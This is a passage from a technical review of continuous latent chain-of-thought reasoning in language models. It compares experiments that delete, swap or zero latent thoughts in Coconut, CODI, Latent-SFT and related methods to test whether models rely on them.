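Rizvi-Martel and colleagues therefore also fed Pythia-1B evenly weighted mixtures of randomly chosen tokens. The entropy fell sharply in the last layers, however many tokens the mixture contained. It stayed near its maximum in a copy of the model with random weights, and the drop appeared gradually across checkpoints saved during training. They conclude that training to predict the next token makes a model commit to one token in its last layers. This would be a problem for Soft Thinking and Coconut, since both take the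 next input from the last layer. However, low entropy only shows that the model is confident about the next token. A Coconut thought is the whole hidden vector, which could still encode other options in directions that the output layer ignores.

### Fine-tuned models and models trained from scratch

For the second setting, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 and three SmolLM2 models on ProsQA with Coconut's method. They then deleted all the thoughts and checked which of the two candidate answers had the higher probability under each model.

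| Model | Written chain | Coconut | Coconut, thoughts deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 85.3% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| SmolLM2 (135 million) | 72.7% | 93.3% | 92.3% |
| SmolLM2 (360 million) | 85.0% | 98.7% | 98.0% |
| SmolLM2 (1.7 billion) | 98.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

Deleting the thoughts lowered the score by at most one point. Logit lens results suggest why. In GPT-2, the final answer had the highest probability from the first thought to the last. In a written chain, by contrast, the next concept on the path had the highest probability until the last step. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues infer that the fine-tuned model finds the answer while reading the question and then copies it from thought to thought. This fits Hao and colleagues' result with pause tokens.

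ProsQA may be too easy to show whether a pretrained model can search in its continuous thoughts. Its longest paths have six connections, and GPT-2 has twelve layers, so a single forward pass may be deep enough for the whole search. The theorems give continuous thoughts an advantage on graphs too large to search in one pass.

In the third setting, the models learned the symbolic version of ProsQA that Zhu and colleagues used. Their thoughts did look like superpositions. The correct next vertex had the highest probability, other neighbours also had substantial probability, and the probabilities moved along the graph from one thought to the next. Deleting the thoughts cut accuracy from 94.5% to 13.8% in a two-layer model and from 91.2% to 34.1% in a twelve-layer model.

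If deleting the thoughts only removed information, the model could still guess between the two candidates and score 50%. It scores 13.8%, so it must be favouring the wrong candidate or predicting something that isn't a candidate. The deletion shows that the model can't work normally without thoughts in those positions, but the logit lens gives better evidence of what they contain.

The twelve-layer model has the same depth and width as GPT-2, so size alone doesn't explain why GPT-2 took the shortcut. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues suspect pretraining, but their comparison doesn't isolate its effect. The models trained from scratch also used a 40-symbol vocabulary instead of English, and at each stage they had to predict only the next vertex, while the fine-tuned models had to predict all the remaining text. A model that first learned to write token chains and then to use thoughts still showed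 superposition, so Rizvi-Martel and colleagues accept that training on tokens can't be the only cause.

#### Width and depth

The models trained from scratch also varied in shape, but all had about 15 million parameters. The accuracies are averages over three runs.

| Layers | Width | With thoughts | Thoughts deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 768 | 96.0% | 30.9% |
| 4 | 544 | 91.8% | 39.7% |
| 8 | 384 | 81.6% | 73.2% |
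| 12 | 320 | 72.4% | 70.0% |

The wide, shallow models relied on their thoughts and did well, while the narrow, deep ones gained little from them. No model with a width of 64 or less reached 70%, even with twelve layers.

These results partly fit the theory. For a vocabulary of 40 symbols, Zhu and colleagues' construction needs 120 coordinates for its content and buffers, more than the narrowest models have. But a width of 320 is well above that, so insufficient width can't explain the 72.4%. Training may be the reason, as it was for the twelve-layer continuous model in *Emergence of Superposition*.

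### Several solutions in one chain

In *LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition*, Deng, Pang and colleagues (2026) report that fine-tuned language models can reason in superposition. They argue that Coconut's thoughts are poor inputs because a model's last-layer vectors are distributed very differently from the token embeddings its first layers normally receive. Their method, Latent-SFT, trains models to reason in soft tokens instead.

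The training has two phases:

1. A copy of the model reads a written solution with a marker after every few tokens. At each marker, it summarises the solution so far as a mixture of tokens. The model must then be able to write the rest of the solution from the question and these mixtures, without seeing the written steps they replace.
2. The model learns to produce the mixtures itself from the question. Random noise in the targets keeps it from memorising them.

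With one thought for every two tokens, Llama-3.2-1B solved 52.4% of GSM8K problems, using about 13 thoughts per problem. A model trained on written chains of thought solved 49.4%, using 70 tokens per problem. Accuracy fell to 41.1% when Deng and colleagues used raw hidden vectors instead of mixtures, so restricting thoughts to mixtures seems to help.

They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled for reasoning. On the competition problems in MATH-500, it scored 79.8% with an average of 759 thoughts, against 73.8% with an average of 2,766 tokens. On AIME 2024, a harder set, it scored 19.2% with thoughts and 17.7% with tokens. The AIME comparison puts the token version at a disadvantage, because its chains averaged 4,016 tokens under a limit of about 4,000, and most were probably cut off before reaching an answer.

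To test for superposition, Deng and colleagues put together several alternative solutions to each GSM8K problem and measured how evenly the thoughts' token probabilities supported them. By this measure, the support was spread over three to four solutions on average, and the second most probable solution had over 60% of the probability of the first.

However, different solutions to one problem often share numbers and calculations. In an example from Deng and colleagues, two solutions both contain 20 × 0.5 = 10, so a thought that summarises only one of them would also support the other. The measure shows that the thoughts contain tokens from several solutions, but not that the model carries each solution forward separately.

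Deng and colleagues measured what the thoughts contain, whereas Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also tested whether the answer depends on them. The two studies used different training methods and tasks, so both sets of results can be right. Deleting Latent-SFT's thoughts, or swapping them between problems, and counting how many answers change would test whether its answers depend on them.

### Deleting, swapping and randomising thoughts

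If a model reasons in its continuous thoughts, changing them should change its answers. Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested this on Coconut and CODI in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*. CODI distils token chains into vectors by training one model in two roles. As a teacher, the model writes out a chain of tokens, and as a student, it produces a fixed number of continuous thoughts. Training pulls the student's internal vectors just before the answer towards the teacher's.

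Researchers trained or obtained versions of GPT-2, Llama 1B and Qwen3-4B with six thoughts each, set one thought at a time to zero, and counted how many answers changed. On GSM8K, 10 to 20% or more of the answers changed for several models. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, the figure was mostly below 10%. The effect was often largest for thoughts in the middle of the chain, and it was smaller in stronger models.

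Li, Bai and colleagues also measured how changing one thought affected what they could read from each later one. In written chains, a step mostly influenced the step right after it. In continuous chains, the influence often skipped steps, and in Coconut it often went straight from an early thought to the last. Zhu and colleagues' graph search would show a pattern more like that of a written chain, because it builds each thought from the one before. But these measurements come from maths problems, where the model may have no graph to search.

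The test for superposition used yes-or-no questions on which a model's sampled runs had produced both answers. It measured the smaller of the two answers' probabilities at each thought, which is high only if both answers still have substantial probability. When the thoughts were read through the model's usual answer format, this value was low from the start. With a separate probe prompt, it was much higher and fell only at the last thought. So whether the model seems to keep both answers open depends on how the thoughts are read. Even a high value would not establish parallel search, since a model can be unsure between yes and no without pursuing a line of reasoning for each.

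#### Why zeros can mislead

Setting continuous thoughts to zero can do more than remove their content, as a chess experiment in *The Weight of Silence* shows. Kshirsagar (2026) trained Qwen3-14B to explain and choose chess moves, replaced parts of the written explanation with continuous thoughts in stages, and then applied reinforcement learning. The share of legal moves rose from 48% to 61% during reinforcement learning, but the model got no better at finding the best move.

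Kshirsagar replaced the thoughts in several ways, both before and after the reinforcement learning. Using the same fixed vector in every position, or random noise of matching size, made no measurable difference. Replacing the thoughts with exact zeros left only 1% of moves legal before reinforcement learning and 9% after it. Deleting the thoughts did only slight damage, so missing information can't explain this collapse, and the zeros themselves must have disrupted the computation. Li, Bai and colleagues' counts of changed answers may partly reflect the same kind of disruption.

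Kshirsagar concludes that the thoughts helped during training by shaping the weights, and that the finished model doesn't use them when it plays. With ten times as many positions, the harm from deleting the thoughts became statistically significant, but replacing them with a fixed vector or noise still had no detectable effect. The experiment covers one model and one game, and determining whether a move is legal may not take much reasoning.

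#### Relying on thoughts without reading them

Wei, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CALR*, separate two questions: whether a model needs its thoughts to answer, and whether those thoughts contain reasoning about the problem at hand. They tested two models that learn compact intermediate states from images of written solutions. RoT's states are continuous vectors, and DLR-SFT's are codes from a finite list. The table gives the approximate percentage of correct answers.

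| What happened to the states | RoT (continuous) | DLR-SFT (discrete) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 43 | 53 |
| Swapped with another problem's | 42 | 53 |
| Replaced by the same constant for every problem | 43 | 53 |
| Randomised | 1 | 52 |
| Deleted | 1 | 51 |

RoT fails completely without its vectors but works just as well with vectors from a different problem. The vectors therefore act as a signal that lets the model answer, and the reasoning must happen elsewhere. DLR-SFT hardly uses its codes, even though intermediate reasoning can be decoded from them. Those codes are discrete, so continuity isn't why these models fail to use the content of their vectors or codes.

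Wei and colleagues attribute the problem to the training objective. In both models, the part that produces the answer has access to the question, so nothing forces it to use the intermediate states. Their method, CALR, trains the vectors with a reader that has no access to the question, so any information the reader needs must come through the vectors. A version of Qwen3-VL-4B trained this way scored 63.8% on GSM8K, compared with 37.8% for RoT with the same number of vectors.

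Models that reason about images are similarly insensitive. *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space* (2026) found that the answers of a model called Monet barely changed when it received the same vector in every position and for every question, or when it received noise or values close to zero instead.

If deleting the thoughts leaves the answer unchanged, the model can answer without them, but it might still use them when they are there. If swapping in thoughts from another problem leaves the answer unchanged, the model isn't using anything problem-specific in them. A changed answer can also mislead, as the zeros in the chess model and the deletions in RoT show.

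*Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) found that transplanting a sequence of thoughts from one problem into another biased the model towards the first problem's answer, which is the most convincing kind of positive result. It also found that dropping the early thoughts changed more answers than dropping only later ones. Some trained models therefore put problem-specific information into their thoughts and use it.

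### Following a calculation step by step

To find out what such information looks like, Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, trained a small CODI model on a task whose intermediate results are known. It had three layers and six thoughts. Starting from a first number $s_1=x_1$, the model has to apply

$$s_t = s_{t-1}\,x_t + 1 \pmod{50}$$

once for each further number. With the inputs 3, 7 and 4, the intermediate result is $3\times7+1=22$, and the answer is $22\times4+1=89$, which leaves 39 modulo 50. The task needs no parallel search, only one calculation after another.

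On problems with two calculations, the model did compute the intermediate result. The logit lens gave the correct value an average probability between 36% and 71% at each of the six thoughts. Liang and Pan then changed the second input and copied vectors from the original run back in. This restored about 80% of the correct answers when done at the first thought, about 70% at the second, and none at later thoughts. Swapping in activations from a problem with a different intermediate result also changed the answer, mainly at the early positions. The last input instead went directly to the position where the model writes its answer.

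When a problem took three calculations, Liang and Pan could still find both intermediate results in the thoughts. With four or more, they could usually find only the last one or two. Limited capacity doesn't explain this, because an intermediate result is a number below 50, which takes less than six bits, and six thoughts leave enough passes for four calculations in a row.

The proposed explanation is how much of the earlier calculation still matters. Multiplying by 10 modulo 50 can give only five different results, so most information about the earlier numbers is lost, and a model can often do well by relying mainly on the last few inputs. If the modulus is prime, multiplying by any nonzero number keeps all values distinct, so the model has to keep track of the whole history. With prime moduli, accuracy dropped and the intermediate results became hard or impossible to find. The model learned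 to shorten the calculation when possible, but otherwise mostly failed to learn the step-by-step method.

### Short solutions, long solutions and deployed models

Training may depend on how much written reasoning the thoughts have to replace. *Training Continuous Chain of Thought Models* (Yerram, He and Choi, 2026) compares what it calls indirect and direct supervision on three kinds of written solution. CODI is indirect, because it uses the written chain only to guide the vectors near the answer. The paper's own method, C-MTP, is direct, because it averages the embeddings of each group of a few tokens in the written solution and trains the model to predict the tokens in the next group. All the targets are known in advance, so C-MTP trains in a single pass, whereas CODI has to produce its thoughts one after another.

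The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The CODI result on MATH is the best from three different numbers of thoughts, and the C-MTP results use groups of two tokens.

| Written solutions | Model | Average tokens | Token chain | CODI | C-MTP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, equations only | Llama-3.2-1B | 27 | 61.9 | 53.0 | 53.3 |
| GSM8K, in sentences | Llama-3.2-1B | 70 | 53.7 | 47.8 | 43.5 |
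| MATH, as the model writes them | Llama-3.2-1B | 350 | 23.8 | 9.9 | 7.4 |
| MATH, as the model writes them | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 547 | 52.8 | 14.5 | 14.2 |

Both methods came fairly close to token chains on the short solutions but lost more than half of the accuracy on MATH. Adding more thoughts didn't fix this. CODI on Qwen scored 12.4% with 6 thoughts, 14.5% with 10 and 13.0% with 20. C-MTP usually got the words right but made mistakes in the numbers or dropped a sign, and one such mistake made the rest of the chain wrong.

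Yerram and colleagues conclude that the usual benchmarks make continuous chains look better than they are. More than half of the problems in the GSM8K training set reduce to 100 structures. On three-step problems whose structures were missing from training, CODI solved 27.1% and C-MTP 42.9%. MATH problems have longer solutions than GSM8K problems but are also harder, so comparing the two doesn't separate the effect of longer solutions from that of harder maths.

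Latent-SFT did better than token chains on MATH-500, which seems to contradict these results. Its model was several times larger and used hundreds of thoughts, while CODI used at most 20. The number of thoughts can't fully explain the difference, because C-MTP used 272 on average with Qwen and still failed. Yerram and colleagues didn't test Latent-SFT or any model above 1.5 billion parameters, so we don't know whether a larger model or a better training method would shrink the drop on MATH.

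None of these studies, two of which date from late July 2026, identifies a deployed model from a leading laboratory that reasons in continuous thoughts. Meta's Coconut was a research experiment on GPT-2. The largest model discussed above that was trained to produce continuous thoughts is Kshirsagar's, with 14 billion parameters. Companies don't have to disclose how their models reason, so a deployed model could still be using continuous thoughts.

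### Why unused capacity does not refute a theorem

Zhu and colleagues' theorem is about expressive power, so it holds regardless of what GPT-2 learns. Refuting it would require a graph that meets its conditions but for which the construction gives the wrong answer. A trained model that ignores its thoughts shows only what gradient descent found from one initialization, dataset and loss.

The loss rewards right answers, whether or not the model uses its thoughts. If GPT-2 can solve ProsQA in one pass, a model that ignores its thoughts has the same loss as one that searches in them, so training doesn't favor the search. Wei and colleagues' reader removes one such shortcut by hiding the question. Another way to remove shortcuts is to use graphs too deep to search in a single pass. If a pretrained model still failed on those graphs, that would be much stronger evidence that current training can't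 make use of the capacity, though the theorem would still hold.
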